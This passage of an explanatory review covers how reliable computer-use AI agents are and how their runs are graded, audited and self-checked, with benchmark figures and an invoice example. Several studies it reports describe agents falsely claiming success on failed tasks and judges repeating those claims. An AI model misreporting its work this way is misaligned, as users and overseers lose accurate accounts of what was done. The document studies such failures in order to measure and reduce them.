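Repeating exactly the same task is an easy test of consistency, because in practice details change between tasks, such as the name and amount on an invoice. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested consistency across repeats and variations together, using questions instead of computer tasks. The 544 questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

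Each model answered every question six times. If it was right *c*<sub>j</sub> times on question *j*, the strictest score for a family is

C(*c*<sub>1</sub>, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(*c*<sub>2</sub>, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(*c*<sub>3</sub>, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(*c*<sub>4</sub>, 4)/C(6, 4).

This estimates the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16, with four attempts at each question.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only on some attempts.

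Failures clustered by question far more than by family. In most families where one of the 12 best models made errors, the errors were all on one of the four questions, so success on one question was weak evidence that the model would succeed on a close variant. If the same holds for computer tasks, an agent that has reliably processed the March invoice could still fail on April's because of a detail that looks trivial to a person.

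About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. This is a concern for agents that work from screenshots.

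The scores probably understate how reliable these models are on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, but nobody measured how consistent people's answers were over repeated attempts.

The test also involves no actions, so a model that miscounts mugs changes nothing, whereas an agent that misreads a row of invoices may send one by mistake. Like the single-click tests, this one leaves out failures that occur only on a live system.

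## Audits of recorded runs and of their graders

Every success rate in the last two sections depends on a grader, and graders make mistakes. They may accept a run that failed (a false pass) or reject a run that did what the user asked (a false fail). To find these errors, researchers have people or models review a run's recorded screenshots, actions and agent reasoning, then compare their judgment with the grader's verdict.

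### Rechecking recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for false fails among 150 public runs that the graders of five benchmarks had failed. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld, and the other 93 were web runs from a collection that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues published in *AgentRewardBench* (2025).

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently sorted the runs into genuine failures, good work the grader had rejected, broken tasks that no agent could have completed, and unclear cases. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they agreed.

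Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. The graders rejected good work in 16 runs (10.7%), and the task was broken in 7 (4.7%).

| Benchmark | Runs | Good work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

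The errors differ because the benchmarks check different things. WebArena often compares the agent's answer with a fixed text. In one task, an agent correctly listed the five of the top ten posts about books that recommended a single book, but the grader marked its answer wrong. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web. One agent looking for a place to eat met an error on one search engine and, on another, a CAPTCHA, which is a test meant to keep out automated visitors. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

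The audit found no wrong verdicts from WorkArena's scripts, which check records in a business system. But it covered only 24 WorkArena runs, so the true error rate could still be nearly 12%. Across all five benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 10% to 22%.

The share of recorded failures that are grader errors also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of good runs and makes no other mistakes. If an agent succeeds half the time, about 5% of its recorded failures are wrong. If it succeeds 90% of the time, 31% are wrong, because there are fewer genuine failures. Some of the remaining failures of the best agents on OSWorld may therefore be grader errors.

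Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they didn't measure false passes and can't tell whether the published scores are too low or too high overall.

Recorded runs help find such faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compared an automated audit of the task files alone with one that also had access to recorded runs. The audit with recorded runs found more major faults on nearly all of the eight benchmarks. Removing the flagged tasks changed the order of systems on public leaderboards.

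### Why the other runs failed

That left 122 genuine failures. For each one, Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Forms it took (number of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 39.3% | Repeating an action that had no effect (36), stopping too early (8), missing or wrong check (4) |
| Planning | 35.2% | Repeating a plan that wasn't working (20), violating the instruction (18), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) |
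| Execution and grounding | 13.9% | Wrong place or control (9), invalid command (6), losing earlier information (2) |
| Other or ambiguous | 11.5% | |

The most common type of failure, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". An agent in this group may have a workable plan, including the next step, but it fails because it doesn't detect that the step changed nothing.

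Execution and grounding account for a surprisingly small share of failures, given how often models miss in single-click tests. One reason may be that agents recover from many misses. Another is that the categories overlap. If an agent clicks beside a button ten times while the screen stays unchanged, the run could count as either a grounding failure or a feedback failure. The two models agreed only moderately on these causes.

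The mix may also have changed, because the web agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models of the same period. Newer agents may repeat useless clicks less often.

### How far the judges agreed

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the runs. That sounds better than it is, because most of the runs were genuine failures and two careless judges would often agree on those by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

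κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models reached 0.71 on the verdicts, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. On the causes of failure they reached 0.41.

The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of their 104 runs, with a κ of 0.59. Between a human group and a model, κ was only 0.19 to 0.32. These runs were harder than average because they included every run on which the models had disagreed. Even so, the result depends a good deal on the judge. Claude marked 7.7% of the benchmark verdicts on these runs as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%.

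Dong and colleagues then withheld the screenshots and had the models judge again from the agent's reasoning and actions alone. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude 13, and their κ on the verdicts fell to 0.60. Without the screenshots, both models missed much of the evidence that the work was done. GPT-5.5 found 8 cases where good work had been rejected, down from 14, and Claude found 6, down from 10.

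### How often model judges pass failed runs

To measure false passes, researchers have people label both successful and failed runs, and then compare a judge's verdicts with the labels. They usually report two figures:

precision = correct passes / all passes

recall = correct passes / all successful runs.

At 70% precision, three passes in ten are false. At 80% recall, the judge rejects one successful run in five.

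Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 web runs and tested 12 model judges on them. None reached 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The benchmarks' own scripts, including those of the four web benchmarks in the audit of failures, were more precise than any model judge, at 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%, meaning they rejected almost half of the successful runs. One script, whose reference answer was "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence containing that name.

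Some of the false passes came from judges that accepted the agent's account. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then claimed in its reasoning that the filter was on, and the judge repeated the claim.

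*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured this effect in customer-service tasks, where agents use software tools instead of a screen. In 36% of 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming a success that the database did not show. Judges rated runs with such wording 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the outcome. Giving the judges the full task specification did not solve the problem. Agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures in telephone support, where a simulated customer could check the result independently.

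Judges are far worse at spotting side effects. When a small judge, GPT-4o mini, flagged a side effect in the runs that Lù and colleagues had labelled, it was right only about 7% of the time. Side effects were rare in these runs, so false alarms easily outnumbered correct flags.

Later judges do better. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, contains 272 OSWorld runs with human labels. The best single judge, the open model GLM-4.5V, marked 22 of the 133 failed runs as successful. In one of the benchmark's examples of an error, a judge didn't detect that an agent had left out the last few characters of a line of text it had to strike through.

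The team then combined three judges, made from two models and two prompts, and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. False passes fell to 9, but 94 runs, about a third of the total, got no verdict.

Two studies report further gains. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a judge that uses criteria written for both the type of task and the specific task. Shi, Wu and colleagues built a judge that can also inspect the computer after the run (*Interactive Reward Agent*, 2026). The last column of the table gives the share of failed runs that each judge passed, calculated from the published figures.

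| Judge | Source | Precision | Recall | Failed runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Lù and colleagues | 69.8% | 83.1% | not given |
| GLM-4.5V | *CUARewardBench* | 82.9% | 77.0% | 16.5% |
| Three judges, unanimous | *CUARewardBench* | 89.8% | 56.8% | 6.8% |
| Judge with task-specific criteria | *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* | 86.8% | 86.5% | about 13% |
| Best judge using screenshots only | Shi and colleagues | 92.6% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
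| GPT-5.5, inspecting the computer | Shi and colleagues | 93.7% | 77.6% | 4.7% |

The rows come from different sets of runs, so small differences between them mean little. Shi and colleagues also used scripts as their reference, whereas the first three rows are based on human labels.

### Fewer false passes, more false fails

Replacing a judge's model with a stronger one can exchange one type of error for the other. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested two established web judges, with their original models and with GPT-5.2, and their own Universal Verifier on two sets of human-labelled runs.

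| Judge and model | False passes, 140 runs | False fails, 140 runs | False passes, 106 runs | False fails, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The false pass rate here is the share of failed runs that a judge passed, and the false fail rate is the share of successful runs that it rejected. With GPT-5.2, both older judges passed fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. The Universal Verifier had the lowest false pass rate in both sets, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

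Much of its advantage comes from its procedure. It writes the criteria from the task alone, before seeing the run, so it can't fit them to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and finally looks for side effects that the criteria don't cover.

Lenient judges can inflate a benchmark's scores. An agent using GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% according to the WebVoyager benchmark's own judge, but 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier.

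Human annotators also miss failures. When annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 of the runs that experts had labelled successful in *AgentRewardBench*, and considered 8 of them failures. Some of these disagreements reflect different standards, and a confident explanation may have swayed some annotators. Still, a judge that disagrees with human labels is sometimes right.

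### Evidence outside the recording

Recordings of runs often lack the evidence needed to judge them. Shi and colleagues classified 321 desktop runs by the kind of evidence a judge needed. In 192, the judge had to examine a file, such as an exported image. In 89, the judge had to check a setting or other hidden state. Only the remaining 40 could typically be judged from the visible interface.

Their judge therefore lists the conditions that should hold and checks each one on the machine, using commands, file readers or the interface itself. With GPT-5.5, this raised accuracy from 78.5% to 86.9%. In one case, an agent had correctly updated a spreadsheet through a command, but the open window still showed the old values. A judge using the screenshots failed the run, while the judge that read the file passed it.

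Inspecting the machine mainly reduced false fails, from about 35% of good runs with the best screenshot-only judge to 22%. False passes changed little, from 9 of 150 failed runs to 8 of 169. Many of the remaining errors arose because the judge had listed the wrong conditions to check, for example by omitting that a setting had to persist, and access to the machine doesn't correct that mistake.

However, inspection can catch a false success. In a case from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent had to switch on "Do Not Disturb". The verifier found no decisive screenshot, so it ran commands on the live desktop and established that the agent had failed. While checking, it opened a pop-up by mistake and had to close it, so a verifier with access to the machine can also cause side effects.

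A larger model isn't necessarily better at finding the evidence needed to judge a run. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same tools for inspecting desktops, phones and websites. Models ranging from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 agreed with the benchmarks' scripts on an average of only 68% to 70% of runs. GPT-5.4 reached 82% on desktop tasks but 58.5% on a hard set of web tasks.

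In one run, the agent had to put notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and never produced a verdict. A small model that Wang and colleagues trained for the job looked for a single slide without notes, found one and stopped. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average agreement with the scripts from 69.6% to 74.1%. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the scripts.

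Where a well-tested script exists, it is the most accurate grader. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts and a model judge with human verdicts on 120 desktop runs. The scripts agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs, and the model judge agreed on 95. The judge missed errors that are tiny on screen, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

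But before they were repaired, the scripts agreed with people only 85.2% of the time. There is also no script for a user's own request, such as "send the March invoice to Anna Berg", so outside a benchmark the choice of grader is often between a model and a person.

### What each error costs

False passes and false fails partly cancel out when a judge only scores a benchmark, but they have very different consequences when its verdict decides whether an agent may proceed. A false fail stops the agent and makes the user review work that was fine. A false pass lets through an error, such as a wrong payment, that nobody has a reason to check again.

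Let *f*<sub>p</sub> be the share of wrong actions that the judge passes and *f*<sub>f</sub> the share of right actions that it stops. As before, *e* is the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes through and *k* the cost of asking the user. If the user catches every error among the stopped actions, the expected cost per action is

*e* × *f*<sub>p</sub> × *L* + [*e* × (1 − *f*<sub>p</sub>) + (1 − *e*) × *f*<sub>f</sub>] × *k*.

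Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 payments, 20 of them are wrong, and each payment that a judge stops leads to a question for the user. At the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on the 106 runs, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o would stop 126 payments and let 12 wrong ones through. The Universal Verifier would stop 322 and let one or two wrong ones through. It therefore requires about 19 more questions for each additional wrong payment it prevents. If a question costs 50 cents, the Universal Verifier is cheaper when a wrong payment costs more than about $9.50. The WebVoyager judge is the better choice for an action that the user can undo for less than that.

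Precision is a poor guide to whether a judge can serve as a gate, because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. GLM-4.5V's precision was 82.9% on a set in which about half the runs had failed. If the agent were right 98% of the time and GLM-4.5V's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be 99.6%, but it would still pass one in six wrong actions. The share of failed runs that a judge passes is a better guide for developers who use it as a gate.

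All of these judges examined finished runs, so they had evidence that would not be available to a gate, which must approve an action before the agent takes it. The best proof that the invoice reached Anna Berg is the mail server's record, which exists only after the agent clicks Send. A gate on that click would have to work from the draft.

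## Agents that check their own actions

Most steps before an irreversible action can be undone, so an agent can usually repair a mistake if it notices it right away. To notice mistakes that early, it has to check its own actions while it works.

### State the expected effect, then compare

The basic method adds two things to the ordinary loop of screenshots and actions. Before each action, the agent writes down the effect it expects. After the action, it compares the new screenshot with that expectation, then continues, retries or stops. The invoice task might run like this:

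| Action | Expected effect | New screen | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "New message" | An empty draft opens | The same inbox | Wait, look again, then retry |
| Attach the PDF | "Invoice March 2026" appears in the draft | "Invoice March 2025" appears | Remove it and attach the right file |
| Enter the recipient | Anna Berg's address is in the "To" field | As expected | Continue |
| Click "Send" | The draft closes and a "Message sent" notice appears | The draft closes, with no notice | Look in the Sent folder and the outbox; stop if the message is in neither |

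The check catches an error only when the result differs from what the agent expected, so a vague expectation lets errors through. Last year's invoice would have passed if the agent had expected only that "a file appears", and a click on Discard would have passed if it had expected only that "the draft closes".

The right response also depends on the action. Clicking "New message" twice does little harm, but after an irreversible action such as "Send", the agent should look for further evidence before it retries.

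### VeriGUI

In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained two small phone agents to check their own actions. The agents are versions of VeriGUI with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both built on Qwen2.5-VL. At each step, the model reasons, checks whether its previous action had the predicted effect, acts, and predicts the effect of the new action. The check returns either "success" or "no change".

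Recordings of phone tasks mostly show actions that worked, so the researchers created synthetic failures. They took a screen from a recording and added a history that listed the next action as already performed, without changing the screen. The correct response is to report "no change" and issue a corrected action. These failures made up 30% of the examples in the first stage of training.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, with the reward

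*R* = *R*<sub>action</sub> + 0.5 × *R*<sub>effect</sub> + 0.5 × *R*<sub>verification</sub>.

The first term is 1 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one. The second measures how closely the stated effect matches a reference description. The third is 1 for a correct verdict, −0.5 for reporting "no change" after an action that worked, and −2 for reporting success when nothing had changed.

The unequal penalties make the model cautious. If it puts the chance that its action worked at *q*, reporting success earns more on average when

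*q* − 2(1 − *q*) > (1 − *q*) − 0.5*q*,

which means *q* > 2/3. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 1/2.

To test the result, the researchers again paired unchanged screens with histories that listed an action as taken. They measured how often a model repeated the failed action and how often it issued the correct one.

| Model | Repeated the failed action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.0% | 35.0% |
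| The same, trained on successes only | 30.4% | 29.7% |
| The same, trained on synthetic failures too | 26.5% | 45.5% |
| VeriGUI-3B (with reinforcement learning) | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% |

Training on successes alone made the small model worse at recovering. GPT-5.1 repeated itself least but also rarely found the right action, partly because it often missed its targets on these screens anyway. Even VeriGUI-7B failed to recover in nearly half of the cases, although it had trained on that kind of failure.

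On live systems, VeriGUI-7B completed 25.1% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 14.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 59.7% of tasks in the browser test MiniWoB++, compared with 47.0%. Ordinary training on phone tasks probably accounts for much of the improvement. In a simulated test of the 3-billion-parameter version, training on successes alone raised completion from zero to 10.0%, adding synthetic failures raised it to 13.3%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 16.7%. Checking also takes time, and VeriGUI-7B averaged 14.6 seconds per task, about 29% longer than its base model.

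### When a failed action changes the screen

VeriGUI is trained on the assumption that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged, so training needs no live phones. Such failures are common. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 1,265 task runs in which 72.3% of failures were timeouts caused by repeating an action that did nothing. The audit by Dong and colleagues also found this to be the most common kind of failure.

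But many failed clicks still have an effect. In *CONCLICK*, about three quarters or more of the wrong clicks landed on another element. For example, a click meant for Send might hit Discard and close the draft. VeriGUI has no verdict for "something else happened", and its definition of "no change" covers any screen that doesn't match the expectation. In every synthetic failure, however, the screen was identical to the one before, so a model could do well in training by treating any change as success.

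The remedy also depends on what the mistaken click did. If it did nothing, clicking again at better coordinates is usually right, but if it hit Discard instead of Send, the Send button is gone and the agent has to find the draft again.

The assumption can also fail when an action works but the screen stays the same. If an agent emails an invoice through a mail program that sends in the background, the screen may not change for several seconds. An agent that takes the unchanged screen for a failure would then send the invoice again.

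The simulated tests share the assumption, since every wrong action in them returns the same screen. A mistaken click on "Delete" uses up one step and has no other effect. The live tests include other kinds of failure, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the gains there as a sign that the model learned a general habit of checking. But those tests recorded only completed tasks, so they don't show how often VeriGUI recognised a harmful change.

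### Checks before the action

Checking the screen after a click can't undo a sent message, so several systems also check actions before performing them. In *GAIA* (2026), the agent proposes several actions, and a second model, called a critic, estimates the probability that each is correct. The agent performs the one with the highest estimate. *VisCritic* (2026) can predict the screen each candidate action would produce and score the action on that prediction. Once the agent has acted, it compares the actual screens from before and after the action. *PrecogUI* (2026) also simulates actions beforehand and checks the layout and content afterwards.

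The predictions can be short text descriptions, sketches of the layout, complete screenshots or HTML code, according to *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026). Detailed predictions take more computing time, and much of the detail is irrelevant to choosing an action.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) compared two kinds of critic with human experts on 200 steps. The critic that judged actions in advance agreed with the experts on about 89% of steps, and the one that compared the screens before and after an action agreed on about 91%. If few of an agent's actions are wrong, most alarms from a critic with that accuracy would be false.

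A prediction also depends on the predictor's input. If it gets only the agent's description, "press Send", it will predict a sent message even if the click coordinates point to Discard. If it gets the coordinates, it may catch that error, but it still can't predict that the mail server will reject the attachment.

Another kind of advance check handles screens that change while the model is thinking. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) has the agent prepare several actions ahead of time, each with a condition. The agent takes an action only if a fast check of the live screen shows that its condition holds before a deadline. In the invoice task, the condition for Send could be that the draft is in front, the recipient is Anna Berg and the March PDF is attached. If a reminder covers the draft at the last moment, the agent doesn't click Send.

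### Checks in the software around the model

Software can test some conditions directly, without asking the model for a judgment. The openJiuwen team at Huawei built a harness, meaning the program that connects a model to the computer, and describes it in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026). An input goes through these steps:

1. The model names the target window and gives coordinates in a full-resolution picture of it, so that no one has to convert them from a shrunken screenshot.
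2. The harness tries to bring that window to the front. If it can't, it sends no input and reports a failure.
3. If it can, it delivers the input, waits 0.8 seconds, and returns a success mark with a fresh picture of the window.
4. Once the agent has saved its work, it can read the file from disk and check the fonts, cell values or layout there.

This harness would keep "Anna Berg" from being typed into a calendar reminder that had just taken the focus. But its success mark means only that the input reached the named window. If the click landed on Discard, the harness would still report success, and the model would have to notice the mistake in the screenshot.

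The harness has the same limit when an agent repeats itself. It refuses a call that has already failed six times in the same way, but it doesn't count a click that arrives and does nothing as a failure. This rule probably would not have stopped the WorkArena agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that would have stopped it. After two identical actions with no visible change, the agent must switch method, for example from the mouse to the keyboard. With Gemini 3 Flash, the paper's loop controls cut the share of steps wasted in loops from 4.9% to 2.8%.

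With Claude Opus 5, the openJiuwen harness scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model and 100-step limit, though openJiuwen counts only mouse, keyboard and window actions toward that limit. The comparison covers the whole harness, including a read-only inspection of the computer before the first action and notes on each application. The openJiuwen team wrote most of the harness's general working rules after observing failures, so part of the gain may be specific to this test.

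To measure the effect of the checks, the openJiuwen team removed the fresh screenshots, the success marks and the failure report for windows that wouldn't come to the front. The agent then completed 47 of 49 tasks instead of all 49. Neither failure was traced to a missing check, and one of the two tasks had also failed in an earlier run of the full harness. The effect on cost was clearer. On 26 image-editing tasks, the estimated cost rose from $31 to $48, and the agent asked to see the screen 195 times instead of 61. Claude Opus 5 still checked its work, but it had to request each screenshot separately.

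The agent could read saved files in both versions, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of that check. But one of the lost tasks, which was to convert uppercase text to lowercase, shows a limit of the check. The agent changed only the passages written entirely in capitals, then read the file and confirmed the change. The expected document had every letter in lowercase. Reading the file verified that the agent had done what it intended, but the agent had misread the instruction.

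Tactile, the tool layer by Liu and colleagues, gets its evidence from the accessibility tree where it can. After an action, it checks for a changed field value, a ticked box or a closed dialog, and it records when the evidence is weak. Its policy also splits risky actions into four phases: locate, draft, verify and submit. For the invoice, the agent would read the recipient and the attachment from the finished draft before clicking Send.

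On a set of Mac tasks, Tactile raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex agent from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was ten points on tasks where the applications exposed useful accessibility data and under six points on the rest. Tactile changes how the agent finds and presses controls as well as how it verifies the result, so the share of the gain due to verification is unknown.

Liu and colleagues also report gains for Claude Code, OpenCode and Goose, but these are upper limits. For each task, they took the best result from three settings, one of which was the baseline agent without Tactile. The score therefore could not fall below the baseline, and the extra attempts alone could have raised it.

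### Errors that self-checks miss

An agent can notice an error and still fail to fix it. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks in business software. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to record a bill dated 20 March 2026. At step 124, it saw that the bill was dated 19 March and clicked "Edit Bill", but it never checked whether the correction had worked. About forty steps later, it paid the bill and ticked both items off its list. Its closing summary gave the date as 20 March, although the accounting system still showed 19 March.

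In another task, the agent looked at the right screen but misread it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a company customer called Arcturus Digital, but it filled in the form in a way that created a private customer named Elena Vasquez, with the company as a detail. It then attached two invoices and a payment to that record. When it checked the accounts, a report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000. The agent took this as confirmation, although the error would produce exactly that line. It lost 10 of the task's 33 points for the wrong customer type.

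These are single cases, but other studies find the same weaknesses more widely. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work in a text terminal. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, and the errors they reported were usually real. But their checks missed many wrong results, and they repaired only 49% of the errors they correctly found. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports that, of the agents tested, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks but scored lowest on recovering from its own mistakes.

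Agents that fail a task often report success. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents failed 125 tasks and reported success on 111 of them. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that finish a plausible series of clicks and declare success without checking the exported file or the saved setting.

Sometimes the screen is misleading. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) planted obstacles in web tasks, including a forged reply confirming that a product return had gone through. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the reply and finished without opening the order status. The forged reply matched what the agent expected, so comparing the screen with that expectation wouldn't have exposed the forgery, and only a second source could have.

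Agents sometimes claim success when they already have evidence that they failed. *RUIBench* (2026) studied coding agents that control robots and found that 82% of Claude Code's failed runs ended with a claim of success. A check that used only the last camera images the agent had received detected 70% of the false claims. Telling the agent about failed actions and retrying them automatically reduced false claims but did not raise the success rate.

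Han and colleagues tried to prevent desktop agents from falsely claiming that they had completed a task. Their agent first lists what must be visible when the task is complete. When it wants to stop, a separate judge rereads the instruction and requires visible evidence for every item, including confirmation of steps such as saving or sending. In one case, the agent had to make a presentation's slide numbers red. The judge rejected its first claim of completion because a number was still grey and the file was unsaved. It rejected the second claim because the file was still unsaved.

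The table shows the success rates with and without this completion check.

| Model and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld, 100 steps | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld, 100 steps | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld, 50 steps | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Windows tasks, 50 steps | 51.3% | 60.4% |

The check helped most on Windows. It made results worse in one setting, perhaps because rejected claims use up the agent's limited steps. The check removed few false claims of completion. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 105 without the check and 91 with it, and Gemini 3 Flash made 102 and 100. The judge was the same model as the agent, so it probably missed many of the same mistakes.

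### Choosing the best of several runs

A developer can run the whole task several times and keep the best result instead of correcting a single run. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this with Agent S3 in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. A model compares the screenshots from before and after each action and describes what changed. For clicks, the model also gets a marker at the pointer's position and an enlarged view of the area, because an agent may wrongly treat a click on Save as successful. A judge then compares the descriptions from all the runs and picks one run.

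Choosing among ten runs per task by comparing them directly raised GPT-5's success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 62.6% to 69.9%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%. The rate for GPT-5 Mini was only 50.4% when another judge scored its ten runs one at a time, so direct comparison seems to matter a great deal.

The judge's choice affected the outcome on 159 tasks, where some runs had succeeded and others had failed. According to the grading scripts, it chose a successful run on 78.4% of these tasks. After the researchers inspected the disagreements by hand, the figure rose to 92.8%. In one of the remaining errors, the written account omitted a number's minus sign. The judge also tended to prefer runs with many visible steps over runs that did the work in a single script.

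Ten runs cost more than $7 per task, compared with 72 cents for one. Using a newer model can raise the score more than the extra runs do. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% in a single run on the leaderboard that Yutori reproduces.

The method can't prevent an irreversible mistake on a live account, because the judge chooses between runs only after the agent has acted in all of them. The runs have to take place in separate copies of the environment, such as virtual machines started from the same saved state.

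Copying the desktop isn't enough, because separate machines can still share e-mail, cloud storage or a shopping cart, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note. In the invoice example, the copy would need its own simulated mail server, or every run would have to stop at the finished draft. The agent would then send the best draft once from the real account. Selecting among runs makes a correct draft more likely, but it doesn't check the final click that sends the e-mail.

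Choosing between proposed actions, as in *GAIA*, avoids this problem because the agent performs only one of them. But it can lock the agent into a poor plan, whereas complete runs can take different routes.

### What each check catches

The following comparison is based on how the methods work, since no study has tested them all against the same errors.

| Check | No effect | Wrong target | Wrong content | Side effect |
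|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic or prediction before the action | Rarely | Sometimes, in time to prevent it | If visible in the draft | If predictable |
| Expected screen against new screen | Usually | If the result looks different | If the expectation names the content | Rarely |
| Window check and fresh picture | If the model notices | Wrong window: yes. Wrong button: if the model notices | If the model notices | Rarely |
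| Accessibility data | Usually, if the tree is accurate | Often | In text fields and settings | Rarely |
| Reading the saved result | Yes | If it left the result wrong | Yes, if the agent looks for the right thing | Only within that file |
| Best of several runs | Often | Often | If another run got it right | If it shows in the accounts |

In the invoice task, the most dangerous error is probably a draft that looks normal but has the wrong content, such as last year's PDF or the address of the other Anna Berg. A new screenshot shows only that a file and an address are there. To catch the error, the agent has to open the attachment and compare the full address with the customer record before it clicks Send.

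Every method in the table is weak at detecting side effects, because the agent checks for the changes it expects and not for unintended ones. An agent that discards a half-written message to another customer while navigating to the invoice can still pass all of its own checks. Catching this error would require listing the drafts and sent messages before the task, then confirming afterwards that the Sent folder contains exactly one new message and that every other draft is still there.

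## Asking the user to confirm

An agent that confuses two contacts named Anna Berg will probably do so again when it checks its own draft, but the user knows which of them should get the invoice. Asking for confirmation lets the user catch the mistake before the invoice is sent, because the agent pauses until the user approves that specific action. This helps only if the agent asks before the right action and the user then notices the error. OpenAI has published several figures on how often its agents ask, but there is much less evidence on what users notice.

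### Forms of control

Approving a single action is only one way for a user to stay in control.

| Form | In the invoice task | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one action | The agent shows the draft and waits before it clicks Send | The user approves without reading |
| Approving a plan | The user agrees to "find the March invoice, attach it, send it to Anna Berg" | The plan is right, but the agent carries it out wrongly |
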